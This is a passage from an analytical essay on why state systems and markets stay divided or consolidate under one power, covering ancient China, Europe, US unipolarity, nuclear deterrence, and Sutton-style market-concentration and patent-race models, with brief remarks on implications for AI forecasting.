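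Around 257 Qin held about half of the territory in the system. In the simple three-state model, where the side with more than half always wins, the other states would soon have been unable to stop it. But in 247 an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that.

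From 236 BC Qin set out to conquer its neighbours outright instead of taking their land piece by piece. It took Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. These states already had working bureaucracies, so Qin could absorb them as new prefectures and counties.

Hui's figures are strong evidence that the other states did little to balance against Qin. They are weaker evidence of which of Qin's advantages mattered most, because Qin had the reforms, the bribes and the divided enemies at the same time. The stories of trickery may be unreliable, because they come from chronicles that later writers compiled. Historians do not agree whether the 600 *li* was an area or a length. Hui argues that Qin could not have won without such methods, but that the result was never certain, and that the same kind of competition can produce either a balance of power or domination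 by one state.

### Europe, on land and at sea

Jack Levy and William Thompson have studied the European great powers from 1495 onwards, a period in which the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each seemed close to dominating the continent. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they summarise their earlier finding that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. So even in the theory's best case, being the strongest state was not enough to provoke an alliance.

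Most scholars accept that no state achieved lasting hegemony over Europe, but they disagree about whether balancing was the reason. Hui mentions several critics who consider the resistance to Napoleon very weak. Austria and Prussia supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, and he often isolated one enemy at a time. Hui still thinks balancing was stronger in Europe than in ancient China, mainly because Britain was so determined to stop France.

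The pattern is different at sea, where great powers were more likely to ally with the leading power than against it. Levy and Thompson (2010) found this in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, which compares the alliances that great powers formed in Europe over five centuries with those they formed in the global maritime system, where the leading power was a trading state with a large navy. There, more dominant leaders faced fewer and smaller opposing alliances, the opposite of what balance-of-power theory would predict if it applied everywhere.

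The article's explanation, which American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes at length, is that an army can cross a border, occupy a country and replace its government, but a navy cannot. The Dutch in the seventeenth century and the British after them had relatively small armies and wanted markets more than European territory. Their rivals resented unfair terms of trade, but this worried them much less than invasion would have. A leading sea power could also offer them trade, money and help against a threatening neighbour on land.

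Alliances against a leading sea power were rare but did occur. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain during the American War of Independence. Janzekovic has also shown that early modern Europeans measured one another's sea power and applied the idea of a balance to it. This qualifies Levy and Thompson's argument more than it contradicts it, because they expected sea powers to worry about each other and argued that land powers mostly did not join such alliances.

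### Why did no alliance form against the United States?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no peer. By the end of the decade, according to Ikenberry, it accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's spending on military research and development. Waltz called this situation unnatural, and many scholars expected other states to start balancing against the United States soon. Some governments disliked the situation. Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, said in 1999 that his country's whole foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles. But France stayed in its alliance with the United States, European defence spending fell, and no great-power coalition formed against the United States.

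One explanation is that other states might have liked to balance against the United States, but its lead was too big for that to be practical. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that once the concentration of power passes a certain threshold, the international system largely stops constraining the leading state. Stuenkel (2015), reviewing the book, called this a bold prediction at a time when many people thought American dominance was about to end.

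Levy and Thompson are not surprised that the other great powers have not allied against the United States. It is a sea power, separated from them by oceans and not seeking their territory, and great powers have seldom allied against such a state.

If only an overwhelming lead prevents balancing, Britain and the Netherlands should have provoked more of it, since neither was as far ahead of its rivals as the United States was in the 1990s. They mostly did not, which supports Levy and Thompson's explanation. Russia and China's nuclear weapons complicate the American case, though. Both countries could feel fairly safe from invasion however strong the United States became, so they needed an alliance less than any of Britain's rivals did.

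Some scholars replied that states were balancing after all, by "soft" means such as diplomatic obstruction. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. China's military build-up is a better candidate because it looks much like internal balancing, which a study that counts only alliances would miss.

The United States was also never a hegemon over the whole system. It could not direct the foreign policies of Russia or China, or even make France support its invasion of Iraq in 2003. The years after 1991 are therefore an example of the main powers keeping their independence without allying against the leader.

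### Balancing and balance are separate questions

At Qarqar, states balanced against Assyria and it fell back, at least for a time. In China, several alliances fought Qin, but Qin still won. After 1991 there was no alliance and no conquest. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four then-recent books and argued that they give strong reasons to reject the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. Nexon also proposed distinguishing three kinds of theory. A theory of balancing explains why states oppose a strong rival. A theory of power balances explains why power is sometimes spread among several states, whether or not balancing is the cause. Balance-of-power theory proper combines the two.

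*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) answered the 2007 study in the same journal. Nexon, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concluded that the evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might still hold if it kept Waltz's account of the pressures on states but dropped his prediction about the result. That version leaves little to dispute, since even Gilpin, who expected hegemony, believed that states without a government above them care about relative power.

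Only the strong version of the theory would have been useful for forecasts about AI, because it would have let someone infer that several rivals would remain simply from the fact that they existed and were trying to survive. The historical evidence does not support that inference.

### What the count depends on

The share of history that counts as balanced depends on where each system begins and ends. In 480 BCE about thirty Greek cities joined to resist the Persian Empire, and they won. If the system is Greece, the case supports balance-of-power theory. But Persia already ruled nearly everything from the Aegean to the Indus, so in a system that includes its whole empire, the Greeks were a few holdouts at the edge of an established hegemony.

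The choice of dates matters just as much. Ancient China was divided for all 435 years from 656 to 221 BCE, so a count of years would favor balance, but a count of how systems ended would favor hegemony because Qin unified China in 221 BCE. Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, but the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire and, with interruptions, kept it until 220 CE. If the count runs to that year, China was divided for about half the time.

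The book by Kaufman and colleagues compares how many decades systems have spent under each polarity, using a database that covers most of known international history. Counting decades avoids judging a system only by how it ended, but someone still has to decide which states were leading powers in each decade. David Wilkinson, who has done much of this work for ancient systems, relies on which states are described as powers in historical narratives. A stricter rule, counting only states with armies able to put up a serious fight against the strongest, would produce shorter lists and might change a decade's classification from multipolar to bipolar or unipolar.

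With those cautions, some periods of division have fairly clear dates:

| System | Period | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient China | 656–221 BCE | 435 years | Qin conquered the other states |
| Macedon, Egypt and the Seleucid Empire | 281–202 BCE | 79 years | Egypt collapsed, its rivals attacked it, and Rome intervened |
| China's Three Kingdoms (Wei, Shu and Wu) | 214–280 CE | 66 years | Wei conquered Shu, and Wei's successor conquered Wu |
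| Northern Qi, Northern Zhou and Chen in China, with their predecessors | 535–589 CE | 54 years | Northern Zhou conquered Northern Qi, and its successor conquered Chen |
| Modern Europe | since 1495 | over 500 years | No state has conquered the rest |

The last Chinese period in the list begins with the north's split in two, which left China with three powers, but the country had already been divided for more than two centuries. The list is too short, and leaves out too much of the world, to show a typical length.

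The three-power systems are also useful because they resemble game theorists' models. The two weaker powers usually sided against the strongest, as Waltz would expect. Macedon and the Seleucid Empire were on good terms for most of the period and sometimes fought Egypt together, and Shu and Wu were allies against Wei for about forty years.

They also held out against worse odds than the simplest models allow. Wei had perhaps 35 million people, or 70 per cent of the total, while Shu and Wu had about 15 million combined. In a model where the larger side always wins, Wei would have conquered both at once, but it needed nearly fifty years to conquer Shu. Mountains protected Shu and the Yangzi River protected Wu, while Wei had long borders to guard and a court that was often in turmoil.

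But when one of the three began to collapse, the other two tended to stop balancing and race each other for its land. As Wei's armies overran Shu in 263, Wu first attacked Wei to draw them off, then sent troops to seize eastern Shu for itself. Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions after rebellion and the death of its king had weakened it. The remaining powers had some reason to do this, since whichever held back would have faced a rival with all of the spoils. But it also allowed a system to go from three powers to one quite quickly. Wu outlasted Shu by only sixteen years, and Chen outlasted Northern Qi by twelve.

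Every hegemony described here also broke up. Qin's lasted fifteen years after unification, Assyria's a little over a century and the Han dynasty's about four centuries. They ended in rebellion, civil war or attack from outside. A singleton could prevent all three, so we can infer little from how long these hegemonies lasted about how long a singleton would last.

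## What conditions have kept state systems divided?

Scholars have no agreed explanation of why some state systems stay divided while others end in empire. The University of Queensland's *Balance of Power vs. Empire in International Relations*, a research project that began in 2022, took this gap as its starting point. Scholars have identified conditions that seem to matter, but each has at least one exception.

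Stuart Kaufman, one of the editors of the 2007 study, had already brought several of these conditions together in *The fragmentation and consolidation of international systems* (1997). At the time, markets were drawing countries together while nationalist movements threatened to break up states from Canada to India, and no leading theory covered both trends. In Kaufman's account, military competition and trade give rulers reasons to build larger states. Their size also depends on how well rulers can administer them and whether the people inside them feel they belong together.

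Military competition can't explain why ancient China and modern Europe ended up so different, because both had plenty of it. Kaufman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about economic motives in their ancient cases, where rulers always wanted their neighbours' resources but could not always conquer them. The more useful conditions are therefore those that make conquest easier or harder, or that affect what a conqueror can do with the land afterwards.

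### Governing and taxing conquered land

Whether one conquest leads to the next can depend on the cumulativity of power, which is how far a state can turn what it wins into further power. Suppose five states have 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 units of power, and the strongest conquers one of the states with 20. If it can use all the power it has taken, it now has 50 units, as many as the three remaining states combined. If it can use only a quarter, it has 35 against their 50, and they can still stop it. If the garrison costs more than the conquered state pays in taxes, the conquest has made the conqueror weaker.

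Distance reduces the military strength a ruler can use. Gilpin called this the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose an army loses half its strength for every 500 kilometres it marches. A state with 150 units of strength that attacks a capital 1,000 kilometres away arrives with 37.5, and a defender with 100 beats it easily. If better roads and supply mean the army loses half its strength only every 2,000 kilometres, it arrives with 106 and wins, even though neither state has grown.

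Distance also slows messages, so a governor far from the capital can ignore orders for months before anybody finds out. Kaufman and colleagues treat administration as a kind of technology that rulers can invent and improve. A system may stay divided for centuries because nobody can govern a large empire, and then change quickly once somebody learns how. Assyria's reforms after 745 BCE and Qin's after 356 BCE are the best evidence for this, since both states had long fought their neighbours before the reforms without gaining lasting control.

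The Mongols conquered more land than either but governed it much less tightly. By the 1260s, about forty years after the death of Genghis Khan, his descendants were fighting one another and the empire had split into four.

Modern Europe is a difficult case for the view that good administration leads to hegemony. By the eighteenth century its great powers had professional officials, regular taxes and large standing armies, yet none of them absorbed the rest. Good administration also helps defenders, who can tax and conscript their own people more easily than an invader can. Administration seems to favour hegemony when one state gets well ahead of the others, as Qin did, and when the losers' provinces are easy to take over. If all the major states improve at about the same pace, they may simply fight larger wars.

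### Mountains and farmland

The geographer Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China had a smoother coast and two great river valleys that were easy to connect. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China proper, the farming country south of the Great Wall and east of Tibet, lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

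*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested Diamond's idea with a computer simulation. The simulation divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, roughly a day's walk. China had 1,415 hexagons and western Europe had 1,285. Every hexagon began as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation ran for 500 rounds of five years each, ending in 1500 CE.

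In each round, cells with more productive farmland were more likely to become involved in a border war. The winner of a war took one cell, and state *i* defeated state *j* with probability

*P* = *Y*ᵢ / (*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ) × 1 / (1 + *g*)

where *Y* is the total productivity of a state's land and *g* measures how much rough terrain, heat or cold hinders conquest. On flat land in a mild climate *g* is zero, so a state with 60 units of productivity beats a state with 40 units 60 per cent of the time. In a cell more rugged than nine-tenths of the others, *g* is at least 2. At exactly 2, the stronger state wins only 20 per cent of the time, the weaker one wins about 13 per cent, and the other two-thirds of wars end with no land changing hands.

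In the simulation, border cells could also break away, especially from states with long borders and difficult terrain. In a war, a state with territory on both sides of a sea could use only a third of the resources from the far side. Otherwise, conquered land added its full productivity to the conqueror's strength, so power on land was highly cumulative by assumption.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's cells and adding up the results. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds, or around 500 CE, and approached 1 by the end of the 500 rounds, when Europe was still at about 0.2.

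They then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Every cell equally productive, obstacles kept | Almost the same as before |
| Obstacles removed, real farmland kept | China still unifies first, but an empire from eastern Europe unites Europe a few centuries later |
| Obstacles removed and every cell equally productive | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

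China has a large, flat and fertile plain in the north, and a state that controlled it could outmatch any other. Europe's good farmland is more scattered, and mountains and seas separate Spain, Italy, Britain and Scandinavia from the rest. In a simulation, either difference was enough to make China unify before Europe. Scattered farmland alone only delayed Europe's unification. Europe stayed divided to the end of the simulation only when it also included mountains and seas.

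We can't determine from these tests whether obstacles matter more because they prevent conquest or because they help provinces break away. In the simulation, a cell's chance of seceding depends on its terrain and climate, so removing the obstacles also ends all secession.

In simulations where states never form alliances or plan ahead, Europe still stays divided. Nexon's distinction between balancing and balance implies that several powers can survive for a very long time simply because none of them can conquer the rest.

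Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think alliances would strengthen their result. Europe had several strong states that could form a coalition, while China's weaker states would join the northern power because resisting it was hopeless. This account fits China's eventual unification better than the events before it. An alliance drove Qin back in 247 BCE, and Shu and Wu held out against the northern state of Wei for decades.

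The simulated Chinese empire is also more durable than the real one. China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911 CE, or about 54 per cent of the time. An empire in the simulation can lose land at its borders, but fights over the throne among generals or members of the ruling family can't make it collapse.

Rome is the obvious exception in Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute its rise partly to its position at the edge of the older eastern states, its skill at absorbing its Italian neighbours, and its unusual readiness for war. They conclude that Rome's rise probably depended on luck. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel emphasises that nobody managed to rebuild the empire in western Europe after it fell, and that the states that followed were fairly similar in strength.

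The emperor Charles V came closest in the sixteenth century, but he had inherited most of his lands and ruled them as separate kingdoms. He had to fight France, the Ottomans and German Protestant princes, often in places far apart. When he abdicated, he divided his territories between his son and his brother.

### A threat from the steppe

China also had dangerous neighbours on the grasslands to its north. The economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argued in 2018 that this encouraged unity. If the main danger comes from one direction, a single government can concentrate its army there and tax the safer provinces to pay for it. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions. A single capital would have been far from most of the frontiers, so separate states could each defend their own part more effectively.

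All ten dynasties that controlled most or all of China proper began north of the Yangzi River, and nearly all kept their capitals in the north. We would expect this if the steppe threat mattered, but also if the northern plain was the best place from which to conquer China. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues added the steppe to their simulation, China unified slightly faster and the overall pattern stayed the same.

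Steppe and frontier peoples sometimes divided China too. In 1127 the Jurchen from Manchuria took the north from the Song dynasty, which kept the south for another century and a half. The Mongols eventually conquered both halves. A severe threat may give a country reason to unite, but it may also be strong enough to split the country.

Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their eight cases. The Greeks lived among mountains and stayed divided, but the Medes united mountainous Iran. City-states also flourished on the plains of Mesopotamia. The Aegean hindered Persia's attempt to conquer Greece, but Rome later used the whole Mediterranean to move troops and supplies.

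These findings do not rule out the simulation's explanation of China and Europe, which depends more on where the mountains are than on how many there are. But they make it risky to call terrain a barrier without considering what transport people had. A sea that protects a country from an enemy without ships may be the easiest route for an enemy with a good fleet.

### Powers from outside

The historian Ludwig Dehio thought Europe's balance had survived because new powers kept entering from its edges. Russia destroyed most of Napoleon's army in 1812 and sent troops to Paris in 1814. Germany defeated France in 1940, leaving Britain as the only great power still fighting. The Soviet Union and the United States then supplied most of the strength that defeated Germany. If Europe had been a closed system ending at the Soviet border, Germany would probably have dominated it.

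Expansion can create new opponents as well as draw in existing ones. When an empire annexes neighbouring land, it puts pressure on the peoples beyond its new border, who may form states to resist. By the third century, the small tribes that Rome had faced across the Rhine in the first had formed larger confederations, including the Franks and the Alamanni.

But an outside power strong enough to rescue a divided system may also be strong enough to take it over. When Macedon threatened its neighbours in about 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon appealed to Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon, and within about sixty years it dominated the whole Greek world.

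Even in Europe, the outside powers that saved the state system also changed it. After 1945 the Soviet Union controlled the eastern half of the continent, and most of the western half depended on American protection. A balance of power remained, but Britain, France and Germany were no longer its leading members.

The world no longer has such outsiders. In *The End of Empire and the Globalization of the Westphalian System*, Deudney and Ikenberry describe how separate regional systems, most of them empires, became a single system of nearly two hundred sovereign states.

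A new rival could still grow inside the system, as China has done since the 1980s. But this takes decades, during which the leading state can see it happening and try to stop it. By contrast, European rulers before 1492 could not hinder the rise of the United States because they did not know that America existed.

### Will people accept a foreign ruler?

Empires are cheaper to run when their subjects obey willingly. If people are strongly attached to their own religion, nation or local ruler, an invader may have to keep troops among them long after winning the war. Kaufman and colleagues therefore expect separate identities to help preserve a balance of power, especially if other states accept that each people should govern itself.

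Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman argued in 2024 that some conquerors could overcome this problem. According to a King's College London summary for a talk by Sharman, the Ottomans in the Near East and the Manchus in China became strong enough to build empires by combining the military methods of the steppe with those of settled societies. They also used what Phillips and Sharman call cultural statecraft to prevent hostile coalitions and win collaborators, adopting the symbols of earlier rulers and giving different groups of subjects different reasons to accept their rule.

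Mehmed II took the title of Caesar after capturing Constantinople in 1453 and appointed a new patriarch for his Orthodox Christian subjects. When the Manchus entered Beijing in 1644, Chinese rebels had just overthrown the Ming dynasty. The Manchus presented themselves as avengers of the last Ming emperor, gave him an honourable burial and kept the examinations through which educated Chinese men became officials. Their rulers also acted as khans to the Mongols and as patrons of Tibetan Buddhism.

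In a review of Phillips's book *How the East Was Won* (2021), Wyatt discusses the related strategy of "define and conquer". The Manchus kept the peoples of their empire distinct and supported each group's separate identity. This could make the groups less likely to unite and give each one something to lose by rebelling. Both dynasties had also begun on the frontiers of larger powers, as the conference paper *From Frontier Principality to Empire* points out, and so had long experience dealing with people unlike themselves.

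Phillips and Sharman argue that divisions between Catholics and Protestants, and later between nations, helped frustrate would-be conquerors in Europe. Charles V's wars with Protestant princes and the Spanish revolt against Napoleon in 1808 both fit this explanation. But identity did not determine which side states took. The Catholic king of France allied with the Muslim Ottoman sultan against Charles in 1536, and many Poles fought for Napoleon, hoping he would restore their country.

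Napoleon's failure also makes it harder to say how much cultural statecraft can achieve. He had the Pope attend his coronation, borrowed symbols from Charlemagne and married the Austrian emperor's daughter in 1810, but Austria joined the war against him three years later. The Manchus succeeded, but they used great violence against Chinese cities that resisted and took nearly forty years to defeat the last Ming loyalists. To separate the effect of legitimacy from that of military strength, we would need to compare the successful conquerors with others who tried similar methods and failed.

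Nationalism has made foreign rule harder to maintain since then. Deudney and Ikenberry write that empire, which they define as one people's direct coercive rule over another, has almost disappeared. Robert Jackson, a scholar of international relations, attributed the end of Europe's colonial empires in large part to other states' acceptance of national self-determination. The colonial powers were also weaker after two world wars, but that alone would not explain why so many colonies became independent states instead of passing to a stronger empire.

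### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy, and the war had ruined much of Soviet industry but left American factories undamaged. Yet the United States did not force the Soviet Union to disarm or give up its bomb programme. During those four years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

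One reason is that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Trained crews needed many hours to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

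American leaders also had little desire to start such a war. They had sent most of their soldiers home, and conquering a country the size of the Soviet Union would have required millions of troops. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency take control of atomic energy, and offered to give up its own bombs once that was done. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because inspections and controls would begin while the Americans still had their weapons. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

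Bad forecasts may have led American leaders to think they had several more years before the Soviet Union got a bomb, and so less reason to act immediately. In 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have one by the middle of 1953. Soviet scientists tested one almost four years earlier, in August 1949, helped by plans that spies had taken from the American project.

Military weakness alone could explain American restraint until about 1948, but it is a less convincing explanation for the following years. By 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful, yet American leaders still did not attack. Their reasons were not necessarily moral, because the danger to Western Europe remained. But their restraint suggests that the number of bombs was not the only factor, and that they were also unwilling to accept the losses a war would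 bring.

The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a country can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon without dominating the world, but weaker evidence that no country in that position could dominate it. A government with more bombs, fewer scruples or a longer monopoly might have behaved differently. The United States would also have had to decide whether to strike without knowing how long its lead would last.

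### Retaliation, occupation and the norm against conquest

Once both sides had many nuclear weapons, a large lead became much less useful. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker destroys 95 per cent of them in a surprise strike. The ten that remain could destroy several of the attacker's largest cities. The attacker may have ten times as many weapons and a far bigger economy, but neither will protect those cities. Strategists call the ability to strike back after such an attack a secure second-strike capability.

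Nuclear deterrence helps a multipolar order last without much balancing, as Russia and China's position after 1991 suggests. Buck-passing, or leaving other states to confront a threat, is also less dangerous for nuclear states than it was for the neighbours of Assyria or Qin. Deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving an attack, and better sensors or AI might make those weapons harder to hide or shield.

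Nuclear weapons do not prevent a state from breaking up. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of them when it split into fifteen countries in 1991. Nuclear deterrence also does little to protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A world of several nuclear powers could therefore remain multipolar while those powers dominated or conquered the weaker states around them.

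Scholars disagree about whether conquest is still profitable. Peter Liberman argued in the 1990s that a ruthless occupier can profit from a modern industrial country. Nazi Germany, for example, took enormous amounts of money, goods and labour from occupied France. Industrial societies have railways, tax offices and police forces that an invader can use, and most people will keep working if the alternative is hunger or prison.

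Stephen Brooks replied in 1999 that changes in production had reduced the benefits of conquest. A factory may now depend on parts, designs and investment from several countries, all of which an invader could lose. Skilled workers may leave, and people under close surveillance are less likely to develop new products. Valerie Bunce had earlier argued that controlling Eastern Europe became a burden on the Soviet economy.

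The two sides' best examples come from different kinds of economy. Occupied France had coal, farms and factories that Germany could use directly, while Brooks was mainly concerned with advanced industries that need international partners. Conquest may therefore still be profitable for a state that wants land, minerals or people, but yield little to one that wants another country's most advanced firms. Profitable occupation isn't enough for hegemony, since Germany gained a great deal from France and still lost the war.

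States have also come to regard conquest as illegitimate. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against another state's territory or independence. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out within seven months. Many of the coalition's members were defending a rule about borders, and some were also protecting oil supplies. The norm can help states act together, because an invasion signals danger more clearly than a gradual increase in a rival's strength.

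RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warned that this norm was crumbling. It called Russia's attempt to capture all of Ukraine the worst recent violation. It argued that if Russia keeps some of the land, other states may be more tempted to start wars of conquest, especially if other governments recognise the change. The norm had never prevented all conquest. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, for instance, though many people saw that as the end of a civil war.

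Great powers have not fought wars of conquest against each other since 1945, but we can't tell how much of this is due to the norm against conquest, because nuclear weapons, nationalism, American power and more complex economies were all present during the same period. The threat of nuclear retaliation is probably the strongest protection for great powers, because it does not depend on an attacker respecting any rule. For small states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, the norm and the burden of occupation matter more.

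| Condition | Direction in which it pushes | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| One state governs much better than its rivals | Towards one power | Assyria lost its empire despite its reforms |
| Conquered resources add to the conqueror's strength | Towards one power | Germany exploited France but lost the war |
| Distance sharply reduces a state's strength | Towards division | The Mongols conquered across enormous distances |
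| Several productive regions with barriers between them | Towards division | Rome |
| One severe threat from a single direction | Towards one power | The Jurchen split China in 1127 |
| Strong powers outside the system | Usually towards division | Rome took over the Greek world |
| Strong separate identities | Towards division | The Ottomans and Manchus ruled many peoples |
| Secure nuclear retaliation | Towards division among nuclear states | The Soviet Union collapsed from within |
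| A norm against conquest | Towards division | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

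## When do markets end with one firm, and when do several survive?

The number of firms a market can support depends largely on the cost of entering it and whether that cost rises as the market grows. If the cost stays the same, larger markets have more firms. If firms can win customers by spending more and more on quality or advertising, even a very large market may support only a few. A single firm is most likely to capture the whole market when each customer it gains makes its product more attractive to the next, or when rivals can merge.

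### The cost of entry

Suppose customers spend a total of *S* on a product whatever its price, which economists call unit-elastic demand. *N* identical firms each choose how much to produce, knowing that extra output will lower the price. In equilibrium, each firm's profit margin is 1/*N* of the price, so with ten firms each keeps 10 per cent of its revenue. Each firm's revenue is *S*/*N*, so its profit is *S*/*N*².

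Entering the market costs *F*, and a firm cannot get this money back if it leaves (a sunk cost). Firms enter until their profit only just covers the cost, when *S*/*N*² = *F*. Therefore

*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton. If *S* is 100 and *F* is 1, the market has room for ten firms, each with a revenue of 10 and a profit of 1. An eleventh firm would reduce each firm's profit to 0.83, below the cost of entry. A market four times as large has room for only twice as many firms, because margins shrink as more firms enter.

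Now suppose that *F* rises in proportion to *S*. The market still has room for only ten firms, however large it grows. That is the limit when *S* is 400 and *F* is 4, and also when *S* is 10,000 and *F* is 100.

*Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) shows that fierce price competition also reduces the number of firms in a wide range of models. In the extreme case, identical firms undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of production. A second firm could never recover its entry cost, so only one would enter.

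### Why the cost of competing can grow with the market

Sutton argues in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms choose some of their sunk costs, such as spending on research and advertising. He calls these costs endogenous. A research programme or an advertising campaign costs the same whether a thousand people buy the product or a million do. A better product earns more in a larger market, so firms spend more as the market grows, and a firm that does not keep up loses its customers. The price of a standard factory is an exogenous sunk cost because technology determines it.

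Ford and Stern give an example in which the basic cost of entry is 101. Firms start to compete on quality when the market reaches a size of about 1,000, which is enough for three firms. By the time the market reaches 10,000, this competition has raised the cost of staying in it to about 1,400, so there is room for fewer than three firms. There would be room for ten if the cost had stayed at 101. Customers still benefit, because quality rises faster than the price.

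More firms survive when the cost of quality rises steeply, because a large advantage is then harder to buy. In this example, doubling quality roughly quadruples its cost, and a very large market supports between two and three firms. If doubling quality multiplied the cost by 64, the same kind of market would support nearly five.

Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Salt and sugar are advertised little, and large markets for them can have many firms. Markets for heavily advertised products such as breakfast cereals stayed concentrated even in large countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested the theory on other data and found support for most of its predictions. As markets grew, minimum concentration fell faster where sunk costs were exogenous, meaning that they were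 not driven by firms' choices about advertising or R&D.

Supermarkets are a good test because they operate in markets of very different sizes. Ellickson, in *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?*, divided the United States into 51 regional markets. Four to six firms made most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Chains in larger markets had invested more in warehouses and distribution to offer a greater variety of products.

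Sunk costs can also preserve competition once firms have paid them. Marvin Lieberman studied 31 chemical products in *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* (2022). After allowing for market size and the cost of entry, he found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs. A firm that cannot sell its plant will keep using it as long as the revenue covers the running costs, even if the plant never earns back what it cost to build.

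Sutton's theory explains why a market might have only three or four firms, but not why it would have one. It may well apply to AI developers, since they can sell a better model to every customer once they have paid to train it.

### Does the leader have more reason to invest?

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns 70 a year and a new product would earn 100. The monopolist would gain only 30, because the new product would replace its old one. A newcomer would gain the full 100.

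Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist must also consider what happens if a rival gets the invention first. Suppose the monopolist will earn 100 if it gets the patent. If the rival gets it, the two firms will compete, and the monopolist will earn 30 and the rival 40. The patent is worth 70 to the monopolist but 40 to the rival, so the monopolist will outspend the rival and keep its monopoly. It has this incentive whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms together, which is usually true because competition lowers prices.

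Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the firm that spends the most is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that when success is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than its challenger and gets the patent less than half the time. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it keeps profiting from its old product until somebody succeeds. This argument is strongest for major inventions that would make the old product almost worthless. For smaller improvements, the incumbent's fear of competition may matter more.

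A very small lead can decide a race if the follower has no way to get ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe two firms in a race that would be profitable for one but not for both. The firm with more experience always has the better chance of making the discovery. If both continue, the leader will be the first to reach the point where it is worth staying in the race whatever the other does. The follower knows it would have to give up then, so it gives up immediately.

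The follower has more reason to continue if it can overtake the leader. This can happen when research has several stages and the follower might finish one first, or when the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay, during which the follower can catch up. In the model, as this delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead again becomes decisive. Secrecy may therefore help keep a race competitive.

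Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that when two firms can adjust their efforts continually, the gap between them tends to move in whichever direction increases their combined profits after effort costs. The leader usually pulls further ahead if one dominant firm and one weak firm earn more in total than two equal firms, while the gap tends to close if two equal firms would earn more. Exceptions include equilibria in which the follower works harder even though every other effect in the model favours the leader.

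Followers may also choose less promising research that the leader has neglected, because they will never overtake the leader by copying everything it tries. In the model in Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, this makes the follower fall further behind on average, although it sometimes succeeds when the leader fails. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, where the leader copies the follower's course to protect its lead. With more than two boats, the leader can't copy everyone, and the best strategy is much less clear.

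Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, brought many such models together. In their basic case, leaders invest more than followers under these conditions:

- An improvement is worth more to a firm that is already ahead.
- An improvement is worth less to a firm whose rivals are stronger or are investing more.
- Improving does not cost the leader much more than it costs the others.

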